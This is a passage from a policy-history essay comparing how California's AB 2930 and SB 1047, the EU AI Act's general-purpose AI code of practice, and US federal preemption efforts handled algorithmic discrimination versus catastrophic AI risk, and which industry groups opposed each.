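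AB 2930 would not have let people sue when a tool treated them unfairly. Bauer-Kahan's first attempt, AB 331, would have given them that right, but it died in the Assembly's appropriations committee in 2023. She dropped the right to sue from the new bill after business groups objected, as Politico reporter Eric He (2024) noted in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*. The ethics camp wanted companies to be liable to the people they injure, so AB 2930 was already a compromise when she introduced it.

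### The letter of 9 April

On 9 April, 21 trade groups wrote to Bauer-Kahan to oppose the bill. They included groups for insurers, hoteliers, estate agents and staffing agencies, along with TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which published the letter (CCIA, 2024). Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) signed for all of them. The groups agreed that companies must take care to reduce bias, but noted that people also discriminate without software, and hoped that good tools might one day eliminate the problem.

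Their main objection was to the bill's scope. They wrote that it applied to "every industry imaginable" and was too vague about which decisions counted. They asked whether a business that checked its appointment calendar before offering someone an interview would be using an automated decision tool. That example was weak in April, because the bill covered only AI specifically developed, marketed or modified for making important decisions. It became stronger in June, when those words were removed from the definition.

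They also thought the right to opt out had nothing to do with preventing discrimination. They warned that an emergency room might have to interrupt treatment to tell patients about its triage software and offer them an alternative. The opt-out would rarely have applied there, since it excluded decisions in which a doctor had a say. The duty to give notice had no such limit, but legislators could have fixed that with an exception for emergencies.

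The complaint about penalties was valid, because the bill did not define what counted as one violation. If a hiring program wrongly screened out 1,000 people, a court might have counted one violation and imposed $25,000, or counted 1,000 and imposed $25 million. The groups also wanted the bill to make the attorney general the only enforcer, exempt the assessments from public-records requests, and stop cities and counties from writing their own rules.

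Businesses usually raise these objections to new regulation. The groups did not argue that discrimination was a distraction from catastrophic risk, although the safety camp had by then supplied plenty of material for that argument.

### How the bill shrank and stopped

Bauer-Kahan had expected most of this. She told Politico that her opponents would include everyone who had called her the year before to ask "Why don't you just exempt my industry?" By July, separate coalitions of health-care companies, financial firms and insurers were asking for exemptions.

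She made several concessions in June. The bill had defined discrimination as "unjustified" differences in treatment, and now referred to "unlawful" discrimination, as Google and the trade groups had wanted. The assessments became exempt from public-records requests. Other changes made the bill stricter. It had applied when a tool was a "controlling" factor in a decision, and now applied when the tool was a "substantial" factor, because critics feared that a company could escape the law by having a person approve whatever the software recommended.

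The largest change came on 15 August, the day the Assembly's appropriations committee weakened SB 1047. The Senate's appropriations committee amended AB 2930 and approved it by four votes to two (Plural Policy, 2024). The bill now covered only employment, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The amendments removed housing, education, health care, lending, criminal justice and the other areas, along with government agencies. The Civil Rights Department could still take companies to court, but the attorney general could not. Bloomberg reported that legislators may have been trying to reduce the bill's cost.

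Business groups had now obtained much of what they had asked for in April, including a narrower scope, confidential assessments and a single enforcer, though not the enforcer they preferred. The 28 August version, which CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024) summarises, still included the notices and the opt-out.

The Assembly had passed an earlier version by 50 votes to 14, and the employment law firm Fisher Phillips thought the bill was poised to pass (*Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature*, 2024). The final vote never took place. *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 31 August, about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned for the year. Senator Thomas Umberg had requested the move. Fisher Phillips said the bill failed because legislators could not agree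 on a final text.

Cost and industry resistance are enough to explain why both AB 331 and the later discrimination bill failed. AB 331 faced the same kind of business opposition and failed in 2023, before SB 1047 had a text. Someone in the ethics camp could still see the later bill's failure as proof that SB 1047 crowded it out. The legislature ran out of time for a bill about discrimination that had already happened, just after sending Newsom one about catastrophes that had not. Zweifel-Keegan had also observed in August that SB 1047 had received far more attention.

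### Who opposed both bills

The table lists the sixteen organisations. It draws on the two Senate and Assembly analyses of AB 2930, the analysis of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in June 2024, and the groups' letters. "If amended" and "unless amended" are the legislature's terms for conditional positions.

| Organisation | AB 2930 (discrimination) | SB 1047 (frontier models) |
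|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, CCIA | Opposed | Opposed |
| Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed |
| Association of National Advertisers, California Manufacturers & Technology Association, Civil Justice Association of California, Insights Association | Opposed | Opposed |
| California Life Sciences | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
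| BSA, a software trade group | Support if amended | Opposed unless amended |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group | Opposed | Support if amended |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support if amended |
| SEIU California, a labour union | Support if amended | Supported |
| Economic Security California Action | Supported, after amendments | Co-sponsored |

Nineteen organisations had registered outright opposition to SB 1047 by June. Nine of them also opposed AB 2930, and none of the nineteen supported it. This overlap alone does not show bad faith, because trade associations oppose most bills that would cost their members money. The Association of National Advertisers, for example, could sincerely oppose SB 1047 without caring about discrimination. The overlap needs explaining only for the groups that had complained about neglected harms.

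On 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress told a Senate committee that it supported thoughtful regulation of "specific harms", but that SB 1047 would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok (Chamber of Progress, 2024). On 9 April it signed the letter against AB 2930, even though discrimination by hiring software is a specific harm.

CalChamber is a clearer case. In August, in a week when both bills were waiting in appropriations committees, its newsletter repeated Lofgren's complaint about neglected harms, including discrimination. The article did not mention that CalChamber opposed AB 2930, the bill on discrimination. CalChamber's own objections to SB 1047 were different. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) called the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "speculative" and objected to regulating the technology itself. In a letter on 6 September, CalChamber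 (2024) asked Newsom for a veto and complained again that the bill regulated how companies develop AI rather than how people use it. Daylami signed that letter too. Yet AB 2930 was largely about use, since most of its rules on notices, explanations and opting out applied to the business making the decision.

The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce is a milder case. It had signed the April letter, but in August it gave misinformation as its example of what SB 1047 neglected. AB 2930 did not cover misinformation, so the two positions don't directly contradict each other. NetChoice, which called SB 1047's harms theoretical, did not sign the April letter but had signed a similar one against AB 331 the year before.

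Only Oakland Privacy, SEIU California and Economic Security California Action supported both bills or offered to. SB 1047's other two sponsors, Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, do not appear on the committees' lists for AB 2930. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported AB 2930 but do not appear on the June list for SB 1047. The business lobby worked on both bills, while most advocates worked on only one. Arnold and Toner had complained of this lack of a united front.

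The committees' lists of supporters and opponents depend on who has written in about the latest version of a bill. CalChamber, Chamber of Progress and TechNet do not appear in the Senate's July list of AB 2930's opponents, and the bill's two main corporate supporters were no longer on the list of supporters. CalChamber, at least, still counted itself among the bill's opponents the following January.

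### The groups' defence

CalChamber defended its position in *Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2025) by pointing to existing law. California already prohibits discrimination at work and in housing under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, and by businesses in general under the Unruh Civil Rights Act. Both laws apply regardless of technology, so an employer that rejects women on a program's recommendation is as liable as one that rejects them without a program. Google made the same argument to the Senate, and suggested that legislators who doubted it should add a clarifying sentence to the existing laws. Brad Smith of Microsoft had also relied on existing law in 2023.

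Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher whom Lofgren had cited against SB 1047, disagreed. According to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*, she said that companies and their customers often consider themselves exempt when software discriminates. She also thought people needed to know about the software before they could challenge its decision. This is the best reply to CalChamber, which considered notices an "ancillary" burden, unnecessary for preventing discrimination. A rejected job applicant can't know that a program ranked her last, or why, so a right to challenge the decision is of little use to her. AB 2930's notices would have told her about the program.

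The defence is also hard to reconcile with CalChamber's complaint that SB 1047 neglected discrimination. If existing law deals adequately with discrimination by software, SB 1047 did not need to cover it. CalChamber could fairly answer that it was only reporting what a member of Congress had written, but it chose the sentence and presumably hoped that it would persuade legislators.

CalChamber opposed AB 2930 but said it would support a "reasonable" law on automated decisions. Its conditions were a scope limited to high-risk uses, confidential assessments, a single enforcer, no private lawsuits, no opt-out or broad notices, and a bar on separate rules by cities and state agencies. Such a law would keep AB 2930's requirement that companies look for bias before they use a tool, which is one of the things the ethics camp wants. It would drop most of the bill's rights for the people the tool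 judges, who would learn little from the law and could not sue under it.

Some opponents of AB 2930 had no business interest to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the bill a "one-size-fits all" answer to a problem that differs by field, and the California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it by July. Their opposition lends some credibility to the complaint that the bill tried to cover too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was willing to support SB 1047 with amendments, so its positions on the two bills were the opposite of what the distraction charge would predict.

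### Microsoft, Workday and the software trade group

Two companies supported AB 2930 in April. Microsoft told the Assembly committee that "transformative technologies like AI require new rules of the road" and that not every organisation would behave responsibly by choice. This went further than Smith had in 2023. KQED reported that Microsoft took no position on SB 1047, so it can't be accused of using present harms to defeat a frontier bill. Bauer-Kahan thought Microsoft's support took "some of the wind out of the sails of opposition", because a large AI company was admitting that it could comply.

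The other was Workday, which sells software for managing staff and would have been subject to the bill. It called a "wait and see" approach unworkable but also warned against trying to solve every problem with AI in one bill, much as Scott Wiener had in his reply to Lofgren. Workday contributed to the text, which Eric He found similar to draft language the company had been promoting in several states. Critics of the draft objected that it relied on companies' own governance programmes, with no independent auditor, and that the phrase "controlling factor" created a loophole. Workday may have wanted a law it could easily comply with before a state passed a harsher one. It still supported rules on a present harm, which none of SB 1047's outright opponents in June had done.

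Of the business groups in the table, BSA came closest to preferring the ethics camp's bill to the safety camp's. It offered to support AB 2930 if it was amended, and it opposed SB 1047 unless it was amended. Because both positions were conditional, they show a preference but not how much BSA would have accepted.

### The next attempts in California

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which restored most of the areas legislators had cut from AB 2930. The bill would have let people correct and appeal automated decisions. More than 70 organisations opposed it. TechNet ran video advertisements warning about jobs and costs. Andreessen Horowitz, which had also fought SB 1047 but had never claimed to be defending people from biased software, objected to costs "well beyond" California's borders.

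The bill also had opponents outside the technology industry. A group of hospitals feared for patient care, and the policymaking body for the state's courts estimated that the bill could cost the state up to $300 million a year. In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026 to negotiate with Newsom and the opposition. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, said she had never seen so many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped to stop it. Raji was disappointed that the bill wasn't "the priority for AI policy folks at this time", a mild form of the distraction charge, but she also blamed corporate influence.

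The trade groups also opposed safety legislation that year. Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, Wiener's second frontier bill, and CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet also opposed a union-sponsored bill on the use of automated systems to manage workers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

A narrower law on present harms, the No Robo Bosses Act, did pass in 2026 (Hale 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). It was one of several laws the governor signed at the end of September to limit how employers may use AI to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). According to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), the act forbids employers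 to discipline or dismiss anyone based on software alone. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result and the worker must receive a notice. The act protects only current workers, so it would not help a job applicant whom a program ranked last.

### Connecticut and Colorado

Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 descended from AB 331 and, like AB 2930, contained elements of Workday's draft. Zweifel-Keegan was calling it "doomed" by that August, and it never became law. It is a second example of a discrimination bill that failed even though a large software company had promoted the model legislation behind it.

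Colorado's SB 24-205 came from the same source, and the governor approved it on 17 May 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee described it as the first comprehensive state law of its kind. It requires developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 used the same standard for catastrophes, and CalChamber objected that a developer could never know what would count as reasonable when the danger was speculative. That objection is much weaker in Colorado, where courts have decades of discrimination cases to draw on. A group that disliked SB 1047 only because its harms were hypothetical should therefore have found Colorado's law easier to accept. The law nevertheless became a target of federal action against state AI rules.

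## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, 2023–2025

After the European Union passed its AI Act, thirteen experts spent ten months writing a code of practice for the companies that make general-purpose models, and they published every version. The November and December 2024 drafts required the makers of the most powerful models to assess them for large-scale discrimination. The March 2025 draft made that assessment optional but kept the assessments for biological weapons and loss of control compulsory. The ethics camp had long warned of an outcome like this. The successive drafts help to show who wanted the change, whereas the failure of SB 1047 and AB 2930 in California gives only a rough idea of which arguments defeated them.

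### From every foundation model to the largest ones

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by use. Makers of software that ranks job applicants would have many duties because that use counted as high-risk, while makers of spam filters would have almost none. The proposal had no obvious place for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had little choice but to address these models.

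Both the ethics and safety camps wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief, signed by Timnit Gebru among others, arguing that developers of these models should not be able to use a legal disclaimer to pass responsibility to their customers. The Future of Life Institute had also been pressing Brussels to cover the models. The ethics camp usually stresses how people use a system, but in this debate its researchers argued that some of the harm starts with the developer.

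Parliament largely agreed. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023 would have put duties on the maker of every foundation model, whatever its size. The maker would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to examine its training data for bias, document the risks it could not remove and register the model in an EU database.

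OpenAI, which was calling in Washington for future models to be licensed, had already lobbied to keep its existing models out of the Act's high-risk class. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments went further and circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the risk lies in how AI is applied and not in the technology. France had a domestic company to protect, Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products rather than models. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha.

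Microsoft also lobbied in Germany. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists the company's aims for the final negotiations: sensible requirements for the makers of foundation models, and a sensible division of responsibility between them and the companies that build on their models.

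The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Only the makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

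*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, describes the deal as a severe watering-down that left important protections to a voluntary code. This is partly wrong, because the duty to assess systemic risks is binding law and the code is only one way for a company to show that it complies. But the negotiators did drop Parliament's demand that every maker of a foundation model look for risks to fundamental rights.

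The quarrel between the two camps explains little of this. The three governments argued about European competitors and about regulating uses, and their arguments did not depend on calling discrimination or extinction a distraction. The special class for the most capable models resembles what the safety camp wanted, and it came a few months after Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction. But it was also an obvious compromise between a Parliament that wanted duties for all such models and three governments that wanted no duties.

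The compromise rests on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect, either because the model reaches so many people or because of harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

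Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so the list of harms plainly covers discrimination. But small, crude models discriminate too, so it is debatable whether discrimination is "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The negotiators left this question for the people who wrote the code to settle.

### Four versions of one list

The Commission's AI Office chose the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, Matthias Samwald the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on governance. The table shows which risks a company with a systemic-risk model had to assess in each version. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

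| Version | Compulsory risks | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
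| March 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| July 2025 (final) | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example of the further risks that companies must consider |

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, described large-scale discrimination as the risk that an illegal pattern in one model could spread to many companies' automated decisions about people, or to the products they built on it. They excluded deliberate misuse and lawful speech. The December draft also introduced a weaker class of "additional risks", which companies only had to consider. These included privacy, surveillance, sexual images of children and intimate images published without consent. Discrimination and manipulation were the only risks on the compulsory list that the ethics camp had adopted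 as its own concerns.

For each compulsory risk on that list, the company had to define levels of severity, including one it would consider unacceptable, and plan what to do before a model reached that level. It also had to report its results to the AI Office. For an optional risk in the March draft, it had to go further only if it judged the risk to be both reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

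Suppose a developer finds that its model rates a CV lower when the applicant's name sounds Turkish. The December draft would have required the developer to decide how much of this bias was acceptable and to explain its safeguards. Under the March draft, it could have concluded that the bias had nothing to do with advanced capabilities, since smaller models show it too, and taken no further action.

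### What the companies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments about the December draft. Both companies asked, in identical words, for large-scale discrimination to be moved to the optional risks. The two groups took this as proof that the companies had coordinated their lobbying in detail.

One such paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is in the German lobby register. Several model developers endorsed the paper, which is marked confidential and does not name them. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google Germany filed it after sending it to the German digital ministry on 25 February 2025. The March draft came out two weeks later. A shared text would also be a simple explanation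 for the identical wording.

The developers gave three reasons for removing discrimination: it was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, it depended heavily on how other companies deployed the model, and it was therefore hard to measure in the model alone. In the United States, IBM, Meta and Gavin Newsom had all used versions of the deployment argument against a law on catastrophic risk, but in Europe the developers used it against a rule on discrimination. They did not borrow the safety camp's charge that discrimination distracted people from catastrophes, which would have been awkward in a paper that also complained about safety evaluations.

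The companies evidently wanted discrimination off the list, but they worried more about costlier rules. Discrimination took up one paragraph of the seven pages. The developers wrote far more about copyright, documentation and security, and they reserved the phrase "red line" for rules that would give outside testers deep access to their models. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper it sent to the German economy ministry on 10 February, did not mention discrimination. Business Europe, the employers' federation, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

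They had good opportunities to explain those worries. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model developers attended special workshops with the chairs, and US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited. About 350 other organisations were limited to crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the March draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups complained of privileged access for US companies, while others praised the openness of the process but found it too fast and too technical.

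The companies could also refuse to sign. Meta announced in February that it would not, months before the text was final. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some in the EU had come to treat signatures as the measure of success, which let companies trade theirs for weaker rules. The US government added to the pressure. Euronews (2025) reported that its mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code.

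Google's position on discrimination is harder to believe because the company also wanted to delay the rules meant to catch discrimination in deployed systems. In July, Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) listed Google, Meta and Mistral among the companies that wanted the EU to delay the AI Act, partly because the code was late. The Act contains those rules, which cover hiring, credit and welfare software. CalChamber had taken a similar pair of positions in Sacramento.

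### The drafters' reasons and the replies

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged that discrimination and the other optional risks were serious, but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a developer does not know whether a customer will use its model to rank job applicants or to write poems. The employer and the company that sells the hiring program do know, and the Act already gives both of them duties. If the developer also had to assess every way its model might treat people unfairly, it would be guessing at thousands of uses.

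In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, found gaps in each of the other laws. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act's own rules on high-risk systems cover hiring software, but many products built on a large model are not high-risk.

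Even the rules for high-risk products can leave some risks unaddressed. The company that makes a hiring program must manage only the risks it can reduce through the program's design or by giving its customers better information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the company may be unable to remove it, since it cannot retrain somebody else's model, and may not even know about it. As CDT pointed out, the March draft required model developers to record how they had looked for bias in their data, but not to pass this on to the companies that build on their models.

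The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared the model to a car engine to argue that the model itself should be checked. It said regulators set safety standards for an engine and do not rely on certifying each car built around it. The comparison is imperfect, because someone still has to test the car. But the chairs had made much the same point in December, when they wrote about discriminatory patterns spreading from one model into many applications, and the technology had not changed by March.

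The chairs' reading of Article 3(65) was harder to answer. On 25 March eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They were Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the EU's governments, and seven current and former members of the European Parliament from four political groups. Fortune (2025) reported their concern that the Commission might weaken the rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. They wrote that they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary.

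Their legal argument was that the chairs had confused classifying a model with assessing its risks. A model's capabilities decide whether it falls into the systemic-risk class. Once it does, the developer must assess every risk the definition lists, including those to fundamental rights, whether or not the harm comes from the model's most advanced abilities. They cited Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

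The recital is strong evidence of what they wanted. The wording of the definition is less helpful to them, because it requires the risk, not merely the model, to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. On the text alone, the chairs' reading is at least as natural. CDT tried to answer that reading on its own terms by citing research on dialect, which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understand it better. The research shows bias growing with capability in one case, but not that only advanced models are biased, which the strictest reading would require.

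But the chairs had not applied the strictest reading to every risk. Simple models can also write propaganda, so in December the chairs had limited the entry on manipulation to cases specific to high-impact capabilities. They could have limited the entry on discrimination in a similar way and kept it on the list.

They also argued that the change would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by following safety policies that many companies already had, but this reason received less attention. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the children's-rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and fourteen other organisations and individuals, quotes this defence and replies that only one of those policies made a serious attempt to deal with human rights and child abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias altogether.

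The history of the two camps seems to have mattered most here. The company policies grew out of the safety camp's work on dangerous capabilities. Under its December 2023 policy, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which match the four compulsory risks of March 2025 almost exactly. A code modelled on such policies would tend to leave out whatever the companies had left out, even if nobody involved opposed rules on discrimination.

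### Where the safety camp stood

Several of the thirteen drafters came from the safety camp or worked closely with it, including Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 paper in favour of licences for frontier models. The drafts only weakly support the reasonable suspicion that these people gave up discrimination as a compulsory risk to save the risks they cared about. The group had the same thirteen members in December and March, and its December draft kept discrimination compulsory. In that draft, they wrote that they had chosen their list partly by how well international bodies recognised each risk.

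Outside the drafting group, some safety organisations opposed the change. Pour Demain and The Future Society, two think tanks that work on the most advanced models, joined the rights groups in signing the letter to Virkkunen, which called for fundamental rights to return to the compulsory list. Oueslati, who works for The Future Society, and Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, defended both the rights of European citizens and the safety rules in their article. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

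Other safety researchers asked for something else. According to Pulse-Z, a coalition that included Stuart Russell asked the drafters for compulsory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems before release, clear limits beyond which a model would be too dangerous to use, and a way to deal with unforeseen risks. None of these four demands concerned discrimination. Stricter testing would have helped with discrimination only if it had been on the list of things to test for.

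The companies asked for discrimination to be dropped. The safety camp's record is mixed, but it includes no such request. When the rights groups objected, safety organisations supported them, which was more cooperation than either California bill had produced.

### What moved discrimination off the list

Lobbying is the obvious explanation. The developers asked for the change in February and got it in March, after months of privileged access and while it was unclear whether they would sign the code. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that they "got their way".

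However, the chairs already had doubts before 25 February. In the paper that Google filed, the developers noted that the chairs had raised the removal of discrimination as an open question on their comment form. The chairs' December draft suggests why. Its first test for a systemic risk was whether the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and another was whether a developer could assess it. But in the same draft, they traced discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. Anyone applying the tests seriously would have noticed the mismatch. The companies may still have prompted the doubts, since they had also commented on the November draft.

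The developers also did well on copyright and secrecy. A duty to check data from third parties became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it, and under the March draft companies had to publish their safety documents only where this was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But they lost on compulsory outside assessment, which they had complained about in their opening paragraphs. CDT, which disliked most of the draft, welcomed a stronger requirement for independent assessors to examine a model before release. If lobbying alone had decided the text, the companies would probably not have won on a point to which they gave one paragraph and lost on one of their main complaints.

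The drafters' reading of the definition best explains why they dropped discrimination from the list but kept cyberattacks. Pressure from the companies probably explains why they settled a doubtful point by removing a duty instead of rewriting it. The political mood also favoured removal. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the code as facing a "challenging political situation", because the Commission had turned towards cutting red tape since the Act's adoption. At the Paris summit in February, Virkkunen had promised that the code would create no "extra burden".

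The public quarrel between the camps explains least. No company quoted a safety researcher calling discrimination a distraction, and no drafter gave that as a reason. The camps' separate histories did play a part, because safety researchers had helped produce lists of dangers that the companies accepted, while ethics researchers had no comparable company policy to offer the drafters as a model.

### What the July code restored

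The drafters delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default and most straightforward way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to systemic-risk models.

The four compulsory risks from March stayed the same, but the process for identifying others changed. Developers must now consider five types of risk taken from Article 3(65), including risks to fundamental rights, list those their model might pose, and then decide which count as systemic. The examples include risks to non-discrimination and privacy, and sexual images of children.

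The critics thus won back a requirement that a developer whose model marks down Turkish names consider that bias and be able to justify its conclusion. But a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. If the developer decides that the bias fails this test, it does not have to set an unacceptable level of risk or plan safeguards, as it would for cyberattacks. This is better than the March draft but weaker than the December one. The requirement could achieve a good deal if the regulator enforces it firmly, but a timid regulator could accept a page of reasoning as sufficient.

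Most of the large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which lists the risks, and rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency. This fits the impression from the lobbying papers that the companies objected more to other provisions than to the risk list.

### The Digital Omnibus

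In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit and welfare decisions, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. These rules would instead apply once the technical standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Systems built into products such as machinery and medical devices would have until August 2028. But the duties for general-purpose models, including the duty to assess systemic risks, had applied since August 2025 and would keep their timetable.

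The Commission wanted the delay because the bodies writing the standards were behind schedule, and companies would otherwise have to obey rules without knowing how. BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a position paper by Germany's main industry federation, warned in February that the delay might come too late to be useful if it went through the ordinary legislative procedure. It asked the EU to decide the new dates separately from the rest of the package.

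In March 2025 the chairs made it optional for model developers to assess the risk of discrimination, partly on the grounds that the Act already had rules on high-risk systems. Eight months later, the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to sixteen months for hiring and credit software, while the developers' duties on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control stayed in force. The proposal's effect is uneven, though it did not rest on any claim that catastrophic risk matters more than discrimination.

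## Attempts to override US state laws, 2025–2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years, an attempt at preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law). In California, business groups had fought the frontier safety bill and the discrimination bill separately, and some had used the ethics camp's complaint against the safety camp's bill. The federal ban would have blocked both kinds of law, so neither camp could benefit if the other's laws were blocked.

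### What the moratorium would have blocked

The House moratorium covered "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions, and came with no federal AI rules. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, found no precedent for overriding state law so broadly while putting so little in its place. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it overrode state laws on "rates, routes, or services" but let states keep their rules on pilots' licences, damaged luggage and airport zoning. Congress has overridden state law more broadly for medical devices, but it replaced that law with a detailed federal system.

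Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was an obvious target. Under the moratorium, California could have passed SB 53, a pending AI safety bill, but not enforced it.

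Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, the year his institute and seven other groups called the harms SB 1047 targeted "entirely theoretical". In a June 2025 letter supporting the moratorium, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations warned of a "growing patchwork" of state laws and counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced that year. The Chamber had cited Zoe Lofgren's letter against SB 1047, but it now wanted to freeze state laws on discrimination and deepfakes, two of the harms she thought that bill neglected.

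The moratorium was also a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Microsoft had supported California's discrimination bill a year earlier, and Meta's Nick Clegg had called for urgent rules on AI-generated content. A company may have supported a state bill only because Congress was doing nothing. But the moratorium would have removed the state rules without supplying the single federal rule that a company could reasonably prefer to fifty state ones.

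### Who opposed it

The opponents organised in several overlapping groups. In May, Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, gathered more than 140 organisations, including unions, artists and Mozilla, for a letter to House leaders. As quoted in Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, they warned of "serious violations of ordinary Americans' civil rights" and, in the same sentence, of AI that helps to produce biological weapons. The first was a concern of the AI ethics camp and the second of the AI safety camp, and in 2023 each camp had complained that the other's concern was getting too much attention.

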